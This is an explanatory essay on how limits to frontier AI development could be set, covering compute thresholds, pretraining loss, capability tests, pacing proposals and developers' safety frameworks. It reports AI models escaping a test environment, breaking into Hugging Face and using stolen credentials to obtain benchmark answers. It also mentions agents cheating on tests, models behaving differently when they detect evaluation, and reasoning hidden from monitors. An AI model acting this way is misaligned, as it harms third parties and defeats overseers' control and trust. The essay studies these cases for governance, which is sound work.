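# Who can set limits on advanced AI development, and how

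## What a limit on AI development is, and who could impose one

A limit on AI development is a rule that blocks some step in building or using an AI system, either outright or until the developer meets a condition. It can take the form of a company policy, a statute, a government order, a restriction on the sale of chips or a clause in a treaty. Most of the current debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, and the few companies that train them. These frontier developers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The effect of a limit depends heavily on which stage of a model's development or use it applies to.

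### From chips to release

Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised processors. A handful of companies design these chips and even fewer can manufacture the best of them, so a government that controls their sale has some control over who can train one. The United States restricts sales to China through export controls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to keep these controls even while the two countries talk about AI safety (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

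The chips go into a data centre, where tens of thousands or more work on a single job. A site of that size needs land, a great deal of electricity and usually a permit, which an authority can refuse. It is also hard to hide, which makes data centres useful for verification, or checking that another party to an agreement is keeping it.

Next comes the training run. In the first phase, pretraining, the model practises predicting text and other data while software adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Developers then train it further on instructions, feedback and practice tasks, so that it can answer questions or work as an agent, taking many steps on its own towards a goal. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that all this uses. For pretraining a standard language model, a common rule of thumb is:

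training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can calculate this before the run starts, but nobody can reliably predict the finished model's abilities. That is a large part of why legislators have used compute as a threshold, the value at which a duty or a prohibition begins.

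A rule at this stage can forbid a training run, require permission for it or delay it. Anthropic chose to delay one in November 2026, when Amodei announced that the company would wait at least six more weeks to pretrain its next model. The start moved from November to January, according to the technology writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, including for AI research, whether or not the company ever releases it. Developers can use a model heavily in this way long before anyone outside the company sees it. The use that worries people most is automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human labour. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic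 wrote that it had not reached this point, and reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Code shipped is a loose measure of research progress, but the increase shows how much the work has already changed. According to Parekh, Anthropic has since set a small limit on this use too, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one.

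The last stage is release. A developer can offer the model through an app or a paid programming interface and withdraw it later. It can also publish the weights (the model's parameters) for anyone to download, but then it cannot recall the copies. The US government acted at this stage in mid-2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the general launch of GPT-5.6 and offer it in limited-access tiers.

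Choosing among these stages involves a trade-off between acting early and knowing what the model can do. A rule on chips or training takes effect before a dangerous model exists, but whoever applies it has to guess what the model will be able to do. By the time of release, evaluators can test the actual model, but the developer may already have been using it internally for weeks or months.

### Pausing and pacing

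A pause stops some kind of training or release until a condition is met, while pacing slows frontier progress without stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) states that training and technical progress would continue under pacing, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The AI safety commentator Daniel Eth, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *The Pacing of the Frontier* (thezvi), compares pausing to braking a car and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take it from 65 miles an hour to 10,000.

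In practice, the distinction between a pause and a slowdown is less clear. Anthropic's six-week delay counts as a pause for a single training run, but at most a slight slowdown for the whole industry.

People called for a stop to AI development before they called for pacing it. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks this made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of agents that deceive or attack. In his view, extra time is useful only when researchers have models worth studying, and now they do. The argument is reasonable for alignment research, but it applies less to other uses of a delay, such as writing laws or building inspection capacity, which did not depend on how capable the models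 were.

### Who could impose a limit

| Actor | Stages it can reach | Do its rules bind? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | Training, internal deployment and release of their own models | Only the company that adopts them, which can usually also change them |
| National governments | All stages within their territory; chips abroad through export controls | Yes, where a statute or lawful order supports them |
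| US states | Mostly developers' conduct in training, internal deployment and release; data centres through permits | Yes, unless federal law displaces them |
| Regional bodies, such as the European Union | Release on the regional market, and duties during development that come with it | EU law does; many other regional bodies issue only guidance |
| Standards bodies | Any stage for which they write a test or procedure | No, until a law or contract requires the standard |
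| International bodies | Any stage that member states agree to cover, usually through those states | Treaties bind the states that join; declarations do not |

Developers can stop a training run the same afternoon, and they know things about their models that no regulator does. But competition makes it hard for them to slow down alone. Nolan's sources say a company that did so would cede ground to less cautious rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names this problem in its headline. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each still loses by going first. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic in June favoured a pause only if several well-resourced frontier companies in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms.

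Limits that companies set for themselves also raise a question of legitimacy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objects to leaving the industry to police itself. This objection is a good reason not to treat company limits as a substitute for law, though one can still want them in the meantime, since a law takes months or years to pass.

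Governments can bind every company in their territory, but not companies elsewhere. In the United States, federal law can also displace state law on the same matter, which is called preemption. States have passed laws on frontier AI anyway. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three of these laws called recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies a "warning shot" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

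### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In the best known of those reports, OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI can exploit software flaws. It had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test and given them no direct internet access. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get online, then entered Hugging Face's production systems and took solutions to the benchmark. A week later OpenAI added that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

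Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and the damage was small. People were unsettled partly by OpenAI's lack of control. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. The stage at which the intrusion happened matters just as much here. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to the research model, which the company had not released and never intended to release. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

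Amodei cites two reasons for wanting to slow down, the incident and the faster progress of AI since roughly that summer, as AI took on more of the work of building AI. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, no worse in its aims but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's extrapolation, and others might estimate the date or the damage quite differently. Still, it seems hard to dispute that the incident was a failure of control and that the same failure in a more capable system would do more harm.

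On 28 July, one week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

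So the signatories asked for the means to slow down later, but did not ask any company to pause or slow down at the time. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes disagreement among them about what should come next. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned approach is better than a panicked one. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote on the letter's website that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race.

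The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous, according to a copy of the list from that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total had reached 1,224 a day later and 1,324 by early August, with the latter figure quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several senior people at Google DeepMind. The signatories were a modest share of all staff. One tally, which Mowshowitz reproduces (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*), compared the first day's signatures with headcounts from LinkedIn and got 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind together. Those headcounts include sales and office staff, so the share among researchers is presumably higher.

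OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had also helped shape the wording and had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, Axios reported. Meta's chief scientist signed it the same day that the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticised rival laboratories for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

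The Next Web also collected the first objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. This is a serious problem for any American slowdown, but less so for the letter, whose signatories asked for an international effort for roughly that reason. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies "could just stop". The signatories cite competitive pressure, which is only partly convincing. Anthropic's delay four months later suggests that a leading company can slow down by some weeks on its own, though it doesn't show whether one could do so for a year. Other critics suspected established companies of using safety rules to keep out competitors, a charge that is hard to settle without knowing what the rules would be.

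Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, thought the letter was too weak. In clause-by-clause comments that thezvi reprints, he asked what good "security measures" and stronger oversight would do once recursive self-improvement was well under way. If Soares is right, tools for pacing AI development are not enough, and the world needs to be able to stop it altogether. Many of the same tools would be needed either way, because a government would have to verify that a company had slowed down or stopped.

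### Six questions for a concrete plan

The letter leaves nearly all the practical details open, which is why so many people who disagree could sign it. A workable plan has to answer six questions.

1. What does it limit? The object could be chips, training compute, a dangerous capability, internal use or release. "Automated AI development" would need a definition before it could serve, since AI already writes much of the code at frontier developers and a rule would have to say which of that work counts.

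2. At what value does the limit begin? The 2023 letter covered systems "more powerful than GPT-4" and gave no way to measure power. Anthropic's 14-day wait has a number that anyone can read, though the company still has to decide which models count as new frontier models.

3. Who decides that the limit applies? Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a set of published rules linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require before continuing or releasing. Under OpenAI's, the company has pledged to pause development at the "critical" level of risk until it can build better controls. Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face incident might have crossed that line. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had, and under its own framework the judgement was OpenAI's to make.

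4. How does anyone check compliance? Amodei's answer is to give independent evaluators, people from outside the developer who test its models or check its safeguards, lasting access much like an employee's. Anthropic has begun doing this, and a White House accord has advocated similar steps for the rest of the industry.

5. What follows a breach? A regulator might impose a fine, order a shutdown or cut off the supply of chips. A company that breaks its own voluntary rule may face nothing worse than embarrassment.

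6. How does the limit end? Some limits expire on a date, as the 14-day wait does. Others last until a condition is met. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which the AI Safety Newsletter reported had more than 50,000 signatories, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The statement names nobody to judge when either exists.

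## Choosing what to limit and where to set the threshold

Most proposals for limiting AI development use one of five quantities: training compute, measured capability, expected harm, company size or speed of progress. Compute and company size are easy to measure in advance but only loosely related to danger. Expected harm is what people care about, but nobody can measure it with much confidence.

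| What the rule limits | What it covers | What it misses | Who can measure it beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Very large training runs | Capable models that took little compute; gains from compute spent at the time of use | The developer, from its plans; outsiders roughly, from its chips |
| Measured capability | Models that can do a specified dangerous thing, however the developer made them | Abilities that nobody tests for or that a model conceals | Nobody before training; the developer can forecast |
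| Expected harm | Any danger, in principle | Dangers that the estimators don't think of | Nobody reliably; experts can guess |
| Company size | Established companies that can afford to comply | Start-ups with strong models and little revenue | Anyone with the company's accounts |
| Speed of progress | Rapid gains inside a company, even without a release | Dangerous models that already exist | The developer, if the rule budgets compute or time |

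### Counting operations

A common rule of thumb for pretraining compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, according to the online guide *Scaling Laws*. That gives:

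C ≈ 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3.2 × 10²³

This is about a thirtieth of 10²⁵, the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and about a three-hundredth of 10²⁶, the level in California's and New York's laws. Training a more modern model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the EU threshold but under the American one. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, at 9 × 10²⁵, is also under the American threshold. Its developer could train it on another 1.6 trillion tokens and still be just below 10²⁶, so a company that wants to stay under a threshold can often do so by training slightly less.

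Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and N should include only those. If the trillion-parameter model used an eighth of its parameters for each token, its training would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 9 × 10²⁵.

Despite these complications, compute has an advantage for a regulator, because an inspector can check the developer's figure against its hardware. A company with 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second but running at 40% of that speed in practice, would need about 58 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. An inspector who knows how many chips the company has and how long it ran them can work out the most compute it could have used.

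### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They first needed a measure of capability that would outlast any single test, so they took 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted one capability number to each model and one difficulty number to each benchmark. A model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. They then related capability to training compute:

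capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The average k across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with a single recipe, was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

At that rate, two years after a legislature adopts a threshold of 10²⁶, a developer can train an equally capable model with

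10²⁶ / 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is less than 3% of the original figure. The table shows the same calculation for other rates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the threefold rate, which is an older estimate. Ho and colleagues get the ninefold rate when they follow the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute to match a 10²⁶ model after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
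| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²³ |

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Estimates for the three LLaMA families ranged from no improvement to a 50-fold gain each year, and Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the family that gave the highest numbers. Their equation also assumes that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally. Davidson (2026) explains why this may be wrong in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, using a hypothetical technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ operations and fourfold at 10²⁵. If many techniques are like that, the savings shrink as the required compute falls, and the later columns of the table are too pessimistic. But even at the threefold rate, a model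 trained at a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could be matched with 10²⁵ about two years later, which isn't long by the standards of legislation.

Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. The *Mechanisms* paper estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations as the year before. Combined with a sixfold efficiency gain, this would cut the cost of a given capability nearly eightfold every year, so more companies could afford it.

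Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but if it fell sixfold each year, it would be close to GPT-3's training compute after three years, and regulators would have to watch many more organisations. A legislature that only wants to cover the strongest models of the day might not need to lower it if frontier developers' training runs grew along with their efficiency, but recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that this growth hasn't been enough.

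### Frontier models below the line

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed this on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and his co-founder Sam McCandlish announced it the same day. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outside estimates had generally been higher.

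*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), the fullest account of the paper, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any one run, even if nothing limited the pace of its research. It would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and further training. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10²⁵ operations. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that would offset about 15 months of improvement.

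The disclosure covers only "most" models, so the strongest may have used more compute. Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models probably did. The 10²⁶ threshold may therefore still cover Anthropic's strongest models, but probably not the ones just below them.

The original post by backslashN adds that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards the attempts that succeed. A rule has to specify whether reinforcement learning counts, because 6ND describes only pretraining. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about six more. If a developer discards most attempts, it spends computation on many tokens that the model never learns from. A second model often grades the attempts,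 and the rule would have to specify whether its operations count too.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher", is harder to handle. The student picks up much of the teacher's ability, yet training one with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes only 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A rule that ignores the teacher's compute is easy to evade through distillation, but counting that compute puts even quite weak students of a big model over the threshold. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because the final training run is such a poor guide to the compute behind them.

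The training total doesn't include the compute used to run the model after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or if many copies work together, so its owner can make it more capable long after the developer has reported the total.

### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's alternative

Kaplan was replying to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare their models by pretraining loss, or by perplexity, which is the same information on a different scale. Loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen:

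loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and better predictions would give a lower loss. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms and data, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

Pachocki proposed "common limits" on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's own data, but does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November.

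OpenAI would reach a loss of 0.70 in about two and a half months if its recent rate of improvement continued. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the acceleration may be partly an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz (2026), who mentions this worry in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts it.

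Kaplan considers loss a much better guide to capability than compute, but gives three reasons not to rely on it alone. First, it leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The figures below compare loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score based on Ho and colleagues' method.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
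| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second reason is that developers can make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, since customers don't pay for a low loss. They could, for example, change how the training run winds down or what the model practises predicting. By contrast, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie to get a poor score on a capability index. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity. Auditors would notice that, but they might disagree about whether a new training objective was an evasion or an ordinary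 improvement.

The third reason is that a rule restricting only pretraining will lead companies to do more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this may be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence, 机器之心 reports misbehaviour scores for four recent Claude models that went through later training together. The scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

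A serious counterargument is that models with a lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, and developers currently rely on reading what their models write. Kaplan admits this and answers that the models doing the monitoring will also improve. I don't think anyone has shown that this is enough. A better monitor can judge what a model does, but it still can't read reasoning that the model never writes.

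Kaplan suggests replacing a single limit with four measurements: loss, kept as an early warning; capability after all training is finished; the model's ability to evade monitoring; and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the company would check the numbers on unreleased models. Kaplan also supports waiting some days before a new model may help with research. This list is more sensible than any one number, but it can't work as a limit until someone specifies which score triggers which duty.

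Larsen and colleagues would accept a limit on loss despite its flaws, as a standard that companies could improve later. Comparing loss across companies is easier than it looks. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token, but a third party could test every company's models on one shared dataset and adjust for this.

### Testing for capability

A rule could apply directly to any model that can do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended network. Developers' safety frameworks mostly take this approach. It requires good tests, which are getting harder to make.

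Tests become less informative as models improve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that scores on MMLU, a popular exam for language models, rose from 43.9% in 2020 to around 90% and then stalled, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, in hours of human work. It put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little data to set an upper bound. Adding harder tasks is expensive, because a human attempt at a single 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000.

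Combining many benchmarks helps, but Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard the newest ones are, since few models have done well on them yet. That would make the scale less reliable at the top, where a legal threshold would need to be precise.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and follow the rules more carefully than usual, or perform worse than it could. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as loss falls. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, but a reassuring result should count for less if the model detected the test.

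Capability can also jump suddenly. Anthropic's unreleased models scored 175.8 on its capability index in August 2026, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November, while its best public model stood at 179.4, according to 机器之心. A limit set at 180 would have applied to one of the company's internal models in September but to none of its public ones, so outsiders who waited for a release would have been at least two months late.

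Ho and colleagues tested whether their index could detect a sudden doubling in the rate of progress. In simulated data, detection usually took two or three months. But in simulations without acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. That false-positive rate is tolerable for an alarm that prompts someone to investigate, but far too high for a rule that automatically stops a company's work.

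### Expected harm and company size

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. In principle this is the right thing to limit, because it measures the risks of a cyberattack and an engineered virus on the same scale. But the probability can be very uncertain. Suppose an accident involving a model would kill 10,000 people, and experts' estimates of its yearly probability range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The expected number of deaths is then between 100 and 0.1 a year, so whether the model meets a limit of one expected death a year depends on which estimate the regulator uses.

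Nuclear and aviation regulators can use such limits because they have long records of failures, but no comparable record exists for frontier AI. Harm is more useful for defining which risks a company must assess. American state laws use it this way, with figures such as 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

A threshold can also be based on company size, such as revenue. Anyone can read revenue from audited accounts before a training run starts, and a revenue threshold spares small firms the paperwork. But revenue doesn't indicate anything about the model. A start-up with billions from investors and no product has no revenue, and a big company may train only weak models. Legislators therefore tend to combine a size threshold with a compute threshold. This limits the duties to companies that can afford them, but a dangerous developer escapes the rule if it falls below either threshold.

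### Limiting the speed

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows" what pacing means or how to implement it. A speed limit in capability points per year would have all the problems of capability tests, plus the difficulty of measuring a rate from a few noisy scores. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This speedup is clear now but was much less obvious in the summer of 2024.

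It seems more practical to limit the inputs to AI progress. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would cap the compute that a company may spend on making its models more capable. The hard part is deciding which work counts toward the cap. They would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress, and they would ignore activities that use very little compute. Counting everything the company does would be simplest, but it would restrict safety research too.

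A cap on research compute also addresses a weakness of limits on individual models. If a company may not train a stronger model but can keep improving its algorithms, the improvements accumulate. Larsen and colleagues warn that they could be stolen, or that the company could catch up very quickly once the limit ended. Capping research compute slows these improvements, although the company could still switch its chips back to capability research once the cap ended.

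Another option is to limit time. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one needs little more than a clock and a definition of "much stronger". Outsiders would still need access to information inside the company to check it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three things they could track: how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic has published its own figures, and plans to have outside evaluators monitor them.

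### Strengthening defences instead

All these difficulties support the view that society should work on withstanding powerful AI rather than limiting its development. The case for resilience rests on the idea that AI's effects depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. A model may do very well on tasks with checkable answers years before a hospital or ministry reorganises its work around it. People can therefore favour resilience without thinking that AI is weak or that its progress will stall.

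One can accept all this and still want some limits. The argument against having any adds that if the effects arrive slowly, there is time to prepare for them, and preparation doesn't depend on finding the right threshold. A hospital with secure software is safer from every attacker, including one using a stolen model, a foreign model or a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train. I think this is the best reason to invest in defences whatever happens with limits, especially since compute thresholds become outdated so quickly.

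People who want limits reply that the defences aren't ready. Larsen and colleagues cite inadequate alignment, security and social preparation as reasons to slow down now. Leicht says the purpose of pacing is to "flatten the curve" so that institutions can keep up. On this view, slow organisations are part of the danger, because a hospital that takes years to adopt AI may take just as long to fix its software, while an attacker can use a new model the day it appears.

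The disagreement depends largely on whether the worst harms can happen before society adopts AI. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before anyone outside the company had adopted the more capable of them. Resilience worked in that case, because Hugging Face's defences contained the intrusion, but it would be risky to assume that defences would also contain a much stronger model. If defenders need another year to prepare for such a model, improving defences won't by itself give them that time.

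## How a developer limits its own models

Most frontier developers have a safety framework that describes the conditions for stopping or delaying their own work. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published theirs later. The frameworks differ in detail, but in most of them the developer names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold, tests models against it, requires safeguards and decides whether to continue.

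### From a named danger to a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, covers four dangers. A model could help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, or help a well-funded team to design new ones. It could sabotage the work of an organisation that relies on it. It could automate research, especially AI research. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, while OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for them and for weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

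Each danger then needs a threshold. OpenAI's other main document, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical. According to Fortune (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

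Automated AI research is harder to define. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also applies if AI's contribution plausibly doubles the rate of progress and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled rate would give:

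9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not count as a doubling, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that AI's help might only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere. This is a sensible way to detect a runaway process, but it means that AI could do a very large share of the research without crossing the second part of the threshold.

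Anthropic originally specified its model evaluations in advance. Since October 2024, it has instead required its staff to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold. The company found that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The change is reasonable because benchmarks quickly stop being useful, but outsiders can check a score more easily than an argument.

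A developer's safeguards depend on the danger. To guard against known biological weapons, Anthropic uses classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), restricts who may bypass them, pays people to find weaknesses and protects the model's weights from theft. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also specifies when safeguards must be in place. A model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, while one rated Critical needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

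Every three to six months, Anthropic's staff write a risk report on its public models and its riskier internal ones, and must explain why the benefits justify the remaining risks. If the company finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The public may therefore learn about such a model a month or more after Anthropic's staff start using it.

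### When a framework requires a halt

Few frameworks firmly require a developer to stop training, and several make their requirements depend on what competitors do. Developers revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Developer and version | Must it ever halt training or internal deployment? | Can a competitor's conduct release it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It must delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models past the automated-research threshold | Yes. The duty applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead or if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards |
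| OpenAI, April 2025, under revision since August 2026 | Yes, development must halt at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate standards | Partly. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No automatic halt, but its response to a dangerous model may include putting development on hold | Partly. It treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good if only one company adopts them |
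| Meta, February 2025 | Yes, development must stop if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta can't reduce the risk | Indirectly. A model may not "uniquely" enable something that a rival's model already makes possible |
| xAI, August 2025 | No, although it may shut down a system in an emergency | There is no duty to halt from which a competitor could release it |

Anthropic's conditions require it to delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with a comparable model can already make such an argument. Anthropic must then delay until it matches their precautions.

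In both situations, Anthropic would lose relatively little by stopping. The duty lapses when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The policy then commits Anthropic to "strongly consider" pausing but does not require it to pause.

OpenAI's clause commits the company to confirm that the danger has really changed before relaxing any limits, to announce that it is relaxing them, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even so, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a Critical model if another laboratory had already released a similar one.

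### How the promises changed

Anthropic's first policy was stricter. It committed the company, as quoted by PC Gamer, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The 2024 revision made the tests and safeguards more flexible but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate protection.

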